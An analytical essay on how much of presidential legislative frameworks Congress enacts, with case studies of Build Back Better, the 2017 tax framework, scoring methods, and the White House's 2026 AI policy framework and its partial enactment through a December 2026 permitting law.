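The House passed its bill by 220 to 213 on November 19. Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, announced on December 19 that he opposed it, and most people assumed it would not pass. In July 2022 Manchin and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, agreed on a much smaller version, the Inflation Reduction Act. It passed the Senate by 51 to 50 and the House by 220 to 207, and Biden signed it on August 16, about ten months after the framework.

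| Request | Inflation Reduction Act | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean energy and climate, $555 billion | About $370 billion | Partly |
| Cheaper health insurance | Larger subsidies extended for three years, no new coverage for poor adults in states that had not expanded Medicaid | Partly |
| Higher taxes on corporations and top earners | A corporate minimum tax and a tax on share buybacks, but no surtax on top incomes | Partly |
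| More money for tax enforcement | $80 billion | Fully |
| Eight others: child care and preschool, home care, family tax credits, hearing coverage in Medicare, housing, higher education, smaller programs for disadvantaged groups, immigration | Nothing, or a trace | No |

The immigration request failed earlier than the rest because the Senate parliamentarian found that it broke the Byrd rule. The final law let Medicare negotiate some drug prices, a provision the October framework had left out. Clean energy and home care had also been in the American Jobs Plan, so they are not entirely new evidence.

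Manchin cited inflation and the national debt. The White House said he had suddenly reversed what he had told Biden. Progressives blamed their own leaders for letting the House pass the infrastructure bill on November 5, which gave up their main leverage over Manchin. None of these accounts explains why Manchin agreed to a smaller bill in July, but all of them depend on the 50–50 Senate, where one member could decide the outcome.

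### The counts and the comparison with technology

| Proposal | Bill text at release | Requests | Fully | Partly | Not enacted | Enacted at least in part in the same Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Security, 1993 | Two months later | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Education, 2001 | No | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Social Security, 2005 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Immigration, 2018 | No | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
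| Infrastructure, 2018 | No | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Build Back Better, 2021 | Yes | 12 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Health care, 2026 | No | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **42** | **5 (12%)** | **9 (21%)** | **28 (67%)** | **12 (29%)** |

As in technology, Congress enacted none of the seven frameworks in full. It enacted five in part and two not at all, though most people would call two of those five, the infrastructure and immigration plans, failures. Education was the only framework in which more than half of the requests became law at least in part. The same was true of five of the eight technology frameworks, counting the American Jobs Plan as a whole.

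| | Technology | Other subjects | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 35 | 42 | 77 |
| Fully enacted | 12 (34%) | 5 (12%) | 17 (22%) |
| Partly enacted | 5 (14%) | 9 (21%) | 14 (18%) |
| Not enacted | 18 (51%) | 28 (67%) | 46 (60%) |
| Enacted at least in part in the same Congress | 7 (20%) | 12 (29%) | 19 (25%) |

Technology requests succeeded more often than other requests, but more slowly. The median successful request took 29 months in technology and 11 months outside it. The 11-month median mostly reflects two laws, No Child Left Behind and the Inflation Reduction Act, which account for 10 of the 14 successes outside technology.

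The gap between 49 and 33 percent probably doesn't reflect a real difference between subjects. Without its three loosely fitting proposals, the technology rate was 36 percent. The combined rates, 22 percent in full and 40 percent at least in part, are also close to those in the much larger samples of presidential requests since 1949.

Recoding a single request changes the 33 percent rate by only 2.4 points. Scoring children's insurance, job training and border funding as failures would lower it to 26 percent, and giving Trump credit for the PBM rules would raise it to 36 percent.

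Adding or removing a whole case changes the estimate far more. Without the education blueprint, the share of requests enacted at least in part falls to 22 percent, and the share enacted in full falls to 3 percent (one of 36 requests). The list also leaves out the 2017 tax framework, most of which became law within three months. Adding it to the full list as six requests, all enacted at least in part, would raise the first share to 42 percent. With only seven cases, including or excluding one proposal can therefore raise the estimate by a quarter or lower it by a third.

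## How much a proposal changes before it becomes law

When Congress enacts any part of a presidential request, it enacts all or nearly all of the request a little more than half the time. But it has not fully enacted any of the fifteen frameworks in the technology and non-technology lists.

Most published success rates combine the chance that Congress acts on a request with how much of the request survives if it does. A forecaster should estimate these separately. Dividing the number of full successes by the total number of full and partial successes isolates how much survives.

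| Requests | Enacted at least in part | Share of those enacted in full or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proposals, 1949–2010 (Villalobos and colleagues) | 218 of 496 | 53% |
| State of the Union requests, 1965–2024 (Hoffman and Howard) | About 696 of 1,871 | 64% |
| Same, Trump and Biden only | 44 of 206 | 64% |
| Fifteen frameworks, 1993–2026 | 31 of 77 | 55% |

Trump and Biden got far fewer requests through Congress than earlier presidents, but the requests that passed kept about as much of their original content. The recent decline in presidents' success therefore seems to come from fewer requests passing, not from heavier rewriting of those that do. The recent figure for how much content survives is based on only 44 successes, so it could easily be off by seven points either way.

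A forecaster who puts the chance of Congress enacting some of a component at 10 percent should put the chance of it enacting nearly all of that component at about 5 or 6 percent.

### Grading the content of a law

A count of signed bills treats a president who got everything and one who got a fragment as equally successful. In *Presidential Success on the Substance of Legislation* (2007), Barrett and Eshbaugh-Soha graded how much the president obtained in 191 important laws passed over 36 years. Their five-point scale is ordinal, so its steps have an order but no fixed size, and a grade of four does not mean the president got twice as much as a grade of two.

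Siewert (2014), in *Presidential Legislative Success*, cites Barrett and Eshbaugh-Soha and three other studies for the finding that presidents get more of what they want under unified government. Siewert also lists Barrett and Eshbaugh-Soha among the scholars who find that a president's own strategy can help, but says most of the field treats party and ideology in Congress as the main influences and strategy as marginal.

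Siewert reduced the five points to four scores:

| Score | Content of the enacted law |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly everything the president wanted |
| 0.66 | Mostly what the president wanted, with one major concession or several minor ones |
| 0.33 | A compromise that mixes things the president liked and disliked |
| 0 | Mostly things the president disliked, or far less than the president sought |

The president's position can change while Congress works on a bill. A president facing a hostile Congress may ask for less and then get a high score for a small result. Siewert compared several kinds of evidence, including Statements of Administration Policy and signing statements, to catch such changes, but conceded that some subjective judgment remains. Scoring a framework is easier because the published text gives a fixed starting point.

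### Looking for combinations of conditions

Siewert used fuzzy-set comparison to look for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany high scores. It can test, for example, whether unified government together with strong public support does so. An ordinary regression would instead estimate how much unified government adds to the score on average.

Siewert scores every law from 0 to 1 on six conditions:

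- party control of both chambers, with full marks only if the president's party has at least 57 senators
- ideological closeness to the middle member of the House and to the senator whose vote would end a filibuster
- public support, based on the president's approval ratings or polls on the policy
- direct lobbying of Congress by the White House
- public remarks about the bill, with full marks for more than four a month
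- low conflict with Congress, judged partly from veto threats

A combination scores the same as its lowest-scoring condition. If the president's party controls both chambers with 53 senators, which scores 0.66, and public support scores 0.33, the combination scores 0.33. A combination counts as sufficient for success if the president's success score is at least as high as the combination's in nearly every law. In this example, a law with a success score of 0.66 would fit, and a law with a score of 0 would count against sufficiency. A condition counts as necessary if success scores almost never exceed the condition's score.

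The method allows for several routes to the same result. It also treats success and failure separately, because the absence of whatever produces success may not produce failure.

The finished study, *It's never easy for the president to get exactly what he wants* (Siewert, 2018), covers 100 important laws under Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama. It found that different combinations of circumstances and presidential actions led to success, and that presidents got more involved when conditions were less favorable. Heavy White House lobbying can therefore be a sign that a bill is in trouble.

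Siewert acknowledges that some of the cutoffs are arbitrary. The early paper proposed repeating the analysis with thresholds of 55 and of 58 to 60 senators to see whether the results changed.

### Why these studies cannot predict passage

Both datasets contain only enacted laws, so they measure how much a president obtains when Congress passes a law, but not how likely Congress is to pass one. Clinton's 1993 health plan, for example, never reached a House floor vote, so it does not lower the average in either dataset.

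In the sample by Villalobos and colleagues, 36 percent of all proposals became law with more than half of their content. Leaving out the proposals that failed entirely raises that share to 83 percent.

Whether a study includes failed bills also affects what counts as success. Siewert puts a compromise law below the halfway mark, but notes that it could reasonably count as a success in a study that included failed bills.

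Predictors of how much a proposal changes can mislead for the same reason. A president who refuses to compromise under divided government may get no law, and the data exclude that case. The remaining laws can make divided government look more favorable to presidents than it is.

### The 2017 tax framework

The tax framework of September 27, 2017 came closer to surviving intact than any other recent framework. It is a favorable case, partly because Congress helped write it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Tax Reform Framework* (2017) lists the participants as the majority party's leaders in the House and Senate, the chairmen of the two tax committees and representatives of the administration. Much of the content came from a plan that House Republicans had published in 2016. The White House's *Unified Framework for Fixing Our Broken Tax Code* (2017) describes the framework as a template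 for the committees, so it was still not binding.

Congress adopted a budget resolution in October that allowed a reconciliation bill to add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2017 Tax Revision (P.L. 115-97)* (2018), the House passed its bill 227 to 205 on November 16 and the Senate passed its own 51 to 49 on December 2. A conference committee merged the two bills. The Senate then removed some language that broke the reconciliation rules and passed the rest 51 to 48, so the House had to vote again. Trump signed the law on December 22, 86 days after the framework came out.

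*P.L. 115-97 and the 2019 Federal Income Tax Filing Season for Individuals* (Guenther, 2019) explains that the removed language included the law's title. People still call the law the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act.

The table below compares the framework's requests, taken from Tax Notes' *Big Six Release Tax Reform Framework* (2017), with the enacted law. The law's terms come from the 2018 report and the Congressional Research Service's *Comparing Key Elements of H.R. 1 to 2017 Tax Law* (2017). "Kept" means that Congress enacted at least 90 percent of the requested change, "altered" means that it moved in the requested direction but less far or by another method, and "dropped" means that it did nothing. Expiry dates have their own column and do not affect the score.

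| Line | Framework | Law | Expires | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deduction | $24,000 for couples, replacing personal exemptions | The same | End of 2025 | Kept |
| Individual brackets | Three: 12%, 25% and 35% | Seven, from 10% to 37% | End of 2025 | Altered |
| Inflation adjustment | A more accurate index | Chained consumer price index | No | Kept |
| Child credit | Larger, plus $500 for other dependents | Doubled to $2,000, plus the $500 | End of 2025 | Kept |
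| Individual alternative minimum tax | Repeal | Higher exemption | End of 2025 | Altered |
| Itemized deductions | End most, but keep mortgage interest and charity | Some ended, state and local taxes capped at $10,000 | End of 2025 | Altered |
| Estate tax | Repeal | Exemption doubled | End of 2025 | Altered |
| Small business income | Top rate of 25% | Up to 20% of income deductible | End of 2025 | Altered |
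| Corporate rate | 20% | 21% | No | Kept |
| Corporate alternative minimum tax | Repeal | Repealed | No | Kept |
| Equipment costs | Deduct at once for at least five years | Deduct at once through 2022, then phase down | End of 2026 | Kept |
| Corporate interest deduction | Partial limit | Limit of 30% of adjusted income | No | Kept |
| Domestic production deduction | Repeal | Repealed | No | Kept |
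| Other business credits | Repeal most, except research and low-income housing | A few cut, most left alone | No | Altered |
| Dividends from foreign subsidiaries | Exempt | Exempt | No | Kept |
| Past profits held abroad | One-time tax, lower on illiquid assets | 15.5% on cash, 8% on the rest | No | Kept |
| Future foreign profits | Tax at a reduced rate | Tax on income from intangibles, and other rules | No | Kept |

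The alternative minimum tax is a second way of calculating tax that limits the use of deductions. It makes some taxpayers pay more than they would under the ordinary rules.

Congress kept 11 of the 17 lines, altered 6 and dropped none. It kept 8 of the 9 corporate and international lines but altered 5 of the 8 on individuals, small businesses and estates. The law would probably score 0.66 on Siewert's scale, since Trump got most of the plan but gave up the three-bracket system and the repeal of the estate tax.

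#### Measuring distance from the old law

The corporate rate shows why a scorer should measure change from the old law. For any line with a number, the share obtained is:

> (old law − enacted law) ÷ (old law − request)

Congress cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent. The framework requested 20, so Congress enacted 14 of the 15 points, or 93 percent of the requested cut. The top individual rate fell from 39.6 to 37 percent against a request for 35, which is 57 percent of the requested cut. But the framework left room for an additional top rate, so a generous coder could give more credit.

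Small business income is harder to compare with the request because Congress used a deduction instead of the requested 25 percent rate. A business owner who could deduct the full 20 percent would pay a top rate of 29.6 percent, which is 68 percent of the way from 39.6 percent to 25 percent. Many high earners got less because the law limited the deduction based on the wages a business paid and barred most high-income doctors and lawyers from using it.

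#### How firm the scores are

Of the 11 lines Congress kept, five had left the main term for the committees to set: the size of the child credit, the inflation index, the interest limit and both tax rates on foreign profits. Congress kept six of the other 12 lines and altered the rest. Vague requests are easier to satisfy, so a framework written in general terms can look more successful than one with numbers.

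The framework asked for no end date on the individual cuts, so a coder could also reasonably count their expiry at the end of 2025 as an alteration. That would move the standard deduction and child credit out of "kept", leaving 9 kept and 8 altered. If the coder also counted the extra point on the corporate rate as an alteration, and counted the failed requests for three brackets and for repeal of the estate tax and individual alternative minimum tax as dropped, the result would be 8 kept, 6 altered and 3 dropped.

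The framework is not a failure on any reading of the evidence, but it would not meet a standard that required Congress to enact all of it.

#### Why the individual cuts expired

The expiry dates came largely from the choice of procedure. Early outside estimates of the framework's ten-year cost were roughly $2.2 trillion to $2.4 trillion, well above the $1.5 trillion limit. Congress's official estimate for the final law was $1.456 trillion, about 61 to 66 percent of the early figures.

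Reconciliation bills also face a Byrd rule objection if they add to deficits after the years covered by the budget. Expiring provisions helped the law avoid this objection. The individual provisions were estimated to cost $139 billion in 2025 and $41 billion in 2026, then raise $83 billion in 2027, when the law as a whole was estimated to raise $33 billion.

Congress made most of the expiring cuts permanent in a second reconciliation law in July 2025. A score based only on the 2017 text would leave out this change, while a score based on today's tax code would credit the framework with permanent cuts that took Congress almost eight more years to pass.

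The law also cut the penalty for not having health insurance to zero starting in 2019, a change the framework had not mentioned. Republicans had spent much of 2017 trying and failing to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which created the penalty, so someone scoring their health plans would count this part of the tax law as a partial success.

### A procedure for scoring a framework

The same steps work for any framework and statute:

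1. **Save the first published text and its date.** Record later White House positions separately, so that a retreat by the president does not turn a loss into a win.
2. **List the requests from the document's own headings before reading the statute.** Leave out requests to preserve existing law and statements of aims, such as a simpler tax form.
3. **Write a test for each line.** If the framework gives a number, use it with the old law as the starting point. Otherwise, state the direction of change and mark the line as vague.
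4. **Find the matching section of the enacted law.** Search other laws from the same period as well, since Congress may have put the provision in an unrelated bill. Use the final text, because House and Senate versions often differ from it.
5. **Score the line as kept, altered or dropped.** Use the 90 percent cutoff for numbers. For a rule, check whether it covers the same people, imposes the same duty and has the same means of enforcement.
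6. **Record expiry dates and delayed start dates.** Calculate the totals with and without counting them as alterations.
7. **List what Congress added.** Note whether the president had asked for the addition elsewhere, accepted it or opposed it.
8. **Have a second person score the list independently.** Report the range where the two disagree.

A scorer comparing frameworks should first list their requests at a similar level of detail or weight each framework equally, because the level of detail affects the share enacted. Of the 77 requests in the two lists, 40 percent were enacted at least in part. Adding the tax framework as 17 separate requests would raise that share to 51 percent, while adding it as six broader requests would raise it only to 45 percent.

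### The usual forms of change

Congress often narrows a request by covering fewer people or imposing a weaker duty. Clinton asked for universal health coverage and got insurance for children in families with modest incomes. Bush asked for private school vouchers, and Congress instead allowed transfers between public schools. A narrowed provision can still satisfy a forecast question about whether "any" federal law on the subject will pass, so the question needs to specify how broad a law must be to count.

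Sunset dates let members support a policy they would not accept permanently, or fit a bill under a budget limit. But they do not always end the policy. Congress kept renewing its three-year ban on internet access taxes and eventually made it permanent. It also made many of the temporary 2017 tax cuts permanent.

Opponents may also get something in return. The framework would have ended the deduction for state and local taxes, but Republicans from high-tax states objected, and the final law let taxpayers deduct up to $10,000. In 1996, local telephone companies accepted competition in a law that also let them sell long-distance service. When a proposal overrides state law, states that already have rules may get an exemption, as states that already taxed internet access did when Congress banned such taxes in 1998.

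Congress can also split a framework into several laws, as it did with Obama's cybersecurity requests and Biden's American Jobs Plan. Congress dropped most of the requests in the Build Back Better framework before passing its climate and health provisions. Splitting lets the popular components pass without the disputed ones, but the White House can no longer use the popular ones to help pass the rest.

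## What happened to the White House's AI requests, 2022 to 2026

The White House made 19 requests for new law in the AI framework it published on March 20, 2026. Congress has enacted parts of two of them, both in a permitting law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026. It has not passed the framework's most disputed component, preemption of state AI laws, which supporters also failed twice to get through Congress in 2025.

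The framework appears to be the only White House AI document that meets the inclusion rule for the case lists, which requires several substantive requests to Congress. Earlier documents were either guidance for agencies and companies or single requests. A forecaster therefore has no earlier AI frameworks from which to calculate a base rate.

### Biden's blueprint and executive order

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. Its five principles were that automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect personal data, come with notice and an explanation, and let people turn to a human instead. The office wrote it as guidance for companies and agencies and stated in it that it was not binding. It contained no list of requests to Congress, so counting it as a failed proposal would wrongly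 lower the success rate.

Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 mostly gave instructions to agencies. In announcing it, the White House made one clear request to Congress, for a bipartisan data privacy law to protect everyone, especially children. Biden had already asked for federal privacy protections in the platform principles of September 2022. The chairs of the two commerce committees published a draft privacy bill in April 2024, but the House committee canceled its markup that June. In one line of his March 2024 State of the Union address, Biden also asked for a ban on AI voice impersonation. Neither request had become law when he left office, and Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

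### The Take It Down Act

Trump's first AI-related request, the Take It Down Act, became law within 11 weeks. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced the first version in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, so they had to reintroduce it. The Senate passed the new bill by unanimous consent in February 2025. Trump endorsed it in an address to Congress on March 4, the House passed it by 409 to 2 on April 28, and Trump signed it on May 19.

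Under the loose attribution rule this is a full success, but it is weak evidence of the president's influence, since the Senate had passed the bill twice before Trump asked for it. It also cannot count as a success for the 2026 framework, because the Act had become law ten months earlier. The White House mentions it there as something for Congress to build on.

### Two failed attempts at preemption in 2025

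The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws on May 22, 2025, as part of the reconciliation bill that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which passed 215 to 214. According to *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, from the Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group that opposed the bill, the moratorium would also have stopped local governments from limiting data centers. The text was broad enough to allow that reading.

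The moratorium then had to comply with the Byrd rule in the Senate, so Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that it would override state protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can copy. Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and moved to strike the provision. The Senate struck it on July 1, by 99 to 1.

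That vote overstates the opposition. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters had little to gain by voting to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to strike it. Republicans soon tried again, which would have surprised a forecaster who read the result as 99 senators against preemption.

They did so in November, using the annual defense bill. On social media, Trump called for a single federal standard, either in the defense bill or as a separate law. A day later, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were again circulating preemption language. Republican governors joined Democrats in opposing it. The final text, which the armed services committees released in early December, left out the preemption language.

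In July the Senate removed the provision in a recorded vote. In December negotiators left it out without a roll call. A count of recorded votes would miss the December attempt, which is probably more informative for a forecaster because Trump had publicly asked for the provision by then and the bill meant to carry it was nearly certain to pass.

### The order that commissioned the framework

Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11, 2025, a few days after the defense text came out. It required the special advisor for AI and crypto and the president's assistant for science and technology to write legislative recommendations, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The order also directed agencies to act against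 state laws without waiting for Congress.

The order also told the advisers not to recommend overriding state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The infrastructure limit had an exception for permitting reforms that apply to projects in general, so the White House already had such reforms in mind in December 2025, when Congress was also working on them.

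### What the White House asked for in March 2026

The advisers finished in 14 weeks. The White House said it looked forward to working with Congress on legislation over the next few months, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has seven sections and 27 main points. Nineteen of the points are requests for Congress to create or change something in law.

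| Area | Main requests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Children and parents | Parental controls over privacy, screen time and content; age checks; features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm; existing child privacy rules applied to AI | 4 |
| Communities | No increase in household electricity costs from new data centers; faster federal permits; action against AI scams; technical expertise in national security agencies; aid to small businesses | 5 |
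| Creators and copyright | A way for rights holders to bargain collectively with AI companies; protection against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness | 2 |
| Free speech | A ban on federal officials pressing technology companies to change content for political reasons; a way for people to seek redress | 2 |
| Innovation | Regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under relaxed rules; federal data in a form suited to AI training | 2 |
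| Workforce | AI training in existing programs; more study of how AI changes jobs; support for land-grant universities | 3 |
| Preemption | A national standard that overrides state AI laws that impose undue burdens | 1 |

Five of the other eight points are about what Congress should not do. Under these points, Congress should not create a new federal body to write AI rules or interfere while courts decide whether training on copyrighted material is fair use (lawful without permission). It should avoid vague content standards and open-ended liability for companies. It should not stop states from enforcing general laws that protect children, and it should leave several other state powers alone. The remaining three points are a call to build on earlier work, a request to keep watching copyright cases, and an explanation of what preemption should cover.

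Congress has so far met all five negative requests by not acting. Counting them would raise the share enacted at least in part from 2 of 19 (11 percent) to 7 of 24 (29 percent). This section leaves them out because they would inflate the record, as Obama's requests for inaction did in the 2015 State of the Union count.

The White House also states some requests more firmly than others. It says only that Congress "should consider" collective licensing and protection against digital replicas for creators, but it wants Congress to require specific features for children's safety. Requirements like these will probably meet more resistance, despite the firmer wording, because companies would have to comply with them.

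#### What preemption would and would not cover

The White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening the use of AI for otherwise lawful activities, or penalizing developers for a third party's illegal use of their models. It wanted states to keep the power to make zoning decisions about data centers, set rules for their own use of AI, and enforce generally applicable laws, including those that prohibit fraud and protect consumers.

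This is narrower than the 2025 moratorium, especially on zoning. But it is hard to distinguish a general law from an AI law. A state rule that companies must test hiring software for bias could count as either, and the framework gives no criteria for deciding.

### The drafts that followed

Senator Blackburn, a member of the president's party, released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act two days before the framework. Alston Privacy found that it generally reflected the framework's priorities. The draft conflicted with the framework on copyright and developers' liability, where the White House had warned against action on fair use and against broad liability. Blackburn also proposed to repeal Section 230, the liability shield for websites, which the framework did not mention.

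The more detailed attempt came from the House. On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a 269-page draft, which Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) calls the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, would have had to undergo audits twice a year.

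| Point | Framework | June 4 draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws on AI development, burdens on lawful use, and penalties for misuse by others | Laws on AI development |
| Duration | No end date | Three years |
| Duties on developers | A "minimally burdensome" standard | Audits twice a year |
| Federal agencies | No new rulemaking body | Existing federal AI programs written into law |

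*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the programs in the last row. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft would also have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035. Congress had limited most of that law to ten years. Renewing an expiring law that companies want to keep gives some members a reason to vote for the rest of a bill.

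The draft had one Democratic sponsor but little Democratic support. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) criticized it for doing too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

If Congress had passed the draft unchanged, the preemption request would count as partly enacted, because the law would have been temporary and narrower than the request. The forecast question on preemption still might not have resolved Yes. It requires a ban covering at least two of four subjects, and a ban on state regulation of AI development clearly covers only one, model safety. A headline about a three-year freeze on state AI laws would not have been enough to tell how the question would resolve.

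In June there was also an offer to trade preemption for online safety laws. The deal was attractive because children's online safety already had broad support in the Senate. It would also combine two of the framework's seven areas, so they would pass or fail together. But it was difficult because many state AI laws are about children, and the White House had said that states should keep enforcing their general child protection laws. The trade had not become law by December 5.

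The FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9925. It was one of dozens of AI bills introduced by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. These positions explain much of the deadlock over preemption. Most Democrats who might accept a national standard want it to include real duties for AI companies, which would move it away from what Trump asked for.

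### The permitting law of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act changed how federal agencies review and approve large energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026. Henderson (2026), in *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House*, counts 14 Democrats among the supporters, so the other 48 must have been Republicans, and neither group could have reached 60 votes alone.

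The House passed it by 249 to 176 after Thanksgiving. That was short of the two-thirds needed under suspension of the rules, so House leaders must have brought it up under a special rule. Given the size of the Republican majority, more than two dozen Democrats must have voted for it.

The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) gives the signing date as December 3. The bill's number is low for this Congress. House bill numbers had already passed 8000 by March 2026, so the Senate probably put its text into an older House bill, as negotiators did with the chip subsidies in 2022.

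#### What the law does

The law has several parts that bear on AI, though most of it concerns other things.

- **Federal reviews.** It changes four environmental statutes, including the National Historic Preservation Act, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). Henderson lists power lines, pipelines, wind and solar farms, mines and oil drilling among the projects that would get faster approval.
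- **Lawsuits.** Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue instead of five years, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). That is about a twelfth of the old period.
- **Transmission.** It gives the federal government more authority over power lines that cross state borders.
- **Electricity costs.** It contains rules meant to keep the cost of powering data centers off household bills. The Associated Press story in MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) describes this in its headline as forcing data centers to pay for energy costs.

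The administration projects $1.5 trillion in investment from the law. The law's supporters gave that figure on the day of signing, and it has not yet been tested.

The two sides in Congress disagreed about what the bill would do for data centers. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warned that it would speed up construction of polluting ones. Supporters answered that it would penalize data centers, and some said it would not help them at all. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both that last claim and the idea that the bill was simply a gift to the industry. Heatmap's polling found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier, which gave both sides reason to exaggerate.

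#### Matching it to the framework

| Request in the framework | What the law does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that new AI data centers do not raise household electricity costs | Rules meant to keep data centers' power costs off household bills | Partly |
| Streamline federal permits for AI infrastructure, so that developers can build or buy their own on-site power | Faster reviews and less time to sue for energy projects in general | Partly |

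Both scores could be higher. The electricity request gave no number, and Congress moved in the requested direction, which was enough to count several vague lines of the 2017 tax framework as kept. But the White House asked Congress to ensure that households would see no increase, and a federal rule about who pays for new power plants and lines cannot guarantee that by itself, because state regulators set most household electricity rates.

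On permits, the White House had singled out on-site and "behind-the-meter" power, meaning electricity that a customer generates without drawing it from the public grid. Congress passed rules for energy projects generally, which cover much more than the White House asked for. A gas plant next to a data center benefits from faster federal review just as any other gas plant does. The law perhaps also does less than the White House asked, because a developer who needs no federal permit gains little.

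A generous coder would score both requests as fully enacted, which would raise the share enacted in full from zero to 11 percent and leave the share enacted at least in part at 11 percent.

#### Whether the framework caused the law

The White House framework probably wasn't the source of the bill's permitting provisions. Four senators wrote the bill over years of talks. In autumn 2025, months before the framework, Mondaq's *Data centers a driving force behind bipartisan permitting reform* described negotiations that depended on the relationship between Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the Senate environment committee, and Sheldon Whitehouse, its senior Democrat. In December 2025 the House passed its own permitting bill, the SPEED Act. DLN News (2025) reported that the Senate was already considering a broader deal with changes to the Clean Water Act and to rules for transmission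 lines.

For a time, the White House was an obstacle to that deal. The administration had tried to cancel approved offshore wind projects, and Senator Whitehouse asked at a hearing why Democrats should agree to a law that the administration would not carry out faithfully. Democrats wanted protection against such cancellations, which an AI framework could not provide.

A narrower bill, the Protect American AI Act (H.R. 8037), would have shielded data center permits from lawsuits over environmental reviews, which is close to what the White House asked for. A House committee delayed its vote on March 26, six days after the framework came out, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026). Congress enacted the general permitting reform that senators had been negotiating rather than the version written for AI.

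The evidence of White House influence is stronger on electricity costs. In March 2026 the White House published the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment for technology companies, and cited it in the framework. The House then took up the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* quotes Representative Gabe Evans as saying that the bill "codifies President Trump's ratepayer protection pledge". Such direct evidence linking a bill to a White House document is unusual.

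The House bill was weak, however. It would have required state regulators to consider a federal standard but let them reject it (E&E News, *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*). Paul Tonko, a senior Democrat on the committee, thought Congress should do more. The House passed the bill (NACo, *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*).

The data center energy bill's prospects looked poor in the Senate. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reports that Mike Lee, who chairs the energy committee, did not see data center legislation as a priority. Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted the Senate to take it up, while Tim Kaine, a Democrat, thought the debate was at a fairly early stage, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. A forecaster relying on these statements would have given the electricity request a low chance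 of passing in 2026, but at least part of it became law in the permitting bill.

Democrats also had their own reasons to want such rules. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, introduced a separate bill on data center costs on August 3. Heatmap News notes that many winning Democrats campaigned on protecting households from higher power bills. Rising demand for power and public anger about prices would have pushed Congress toward the subject even if the White House had published nothing.

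The framework therefore gets credit for two requests under the loose attribution rule and at most one under the strict rule. This is more evidence that requests do better when members of Congress are already negotiating a bill on the same subject.

### The defense bill and the end of the year

The next defense act is the main bill left in this Congress that could carry the White House's AI requests. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The previous year's version passed the House by 35 votes. The armed services committees had not released a final text by December 5, so no part of the framework had become law through the act by then.

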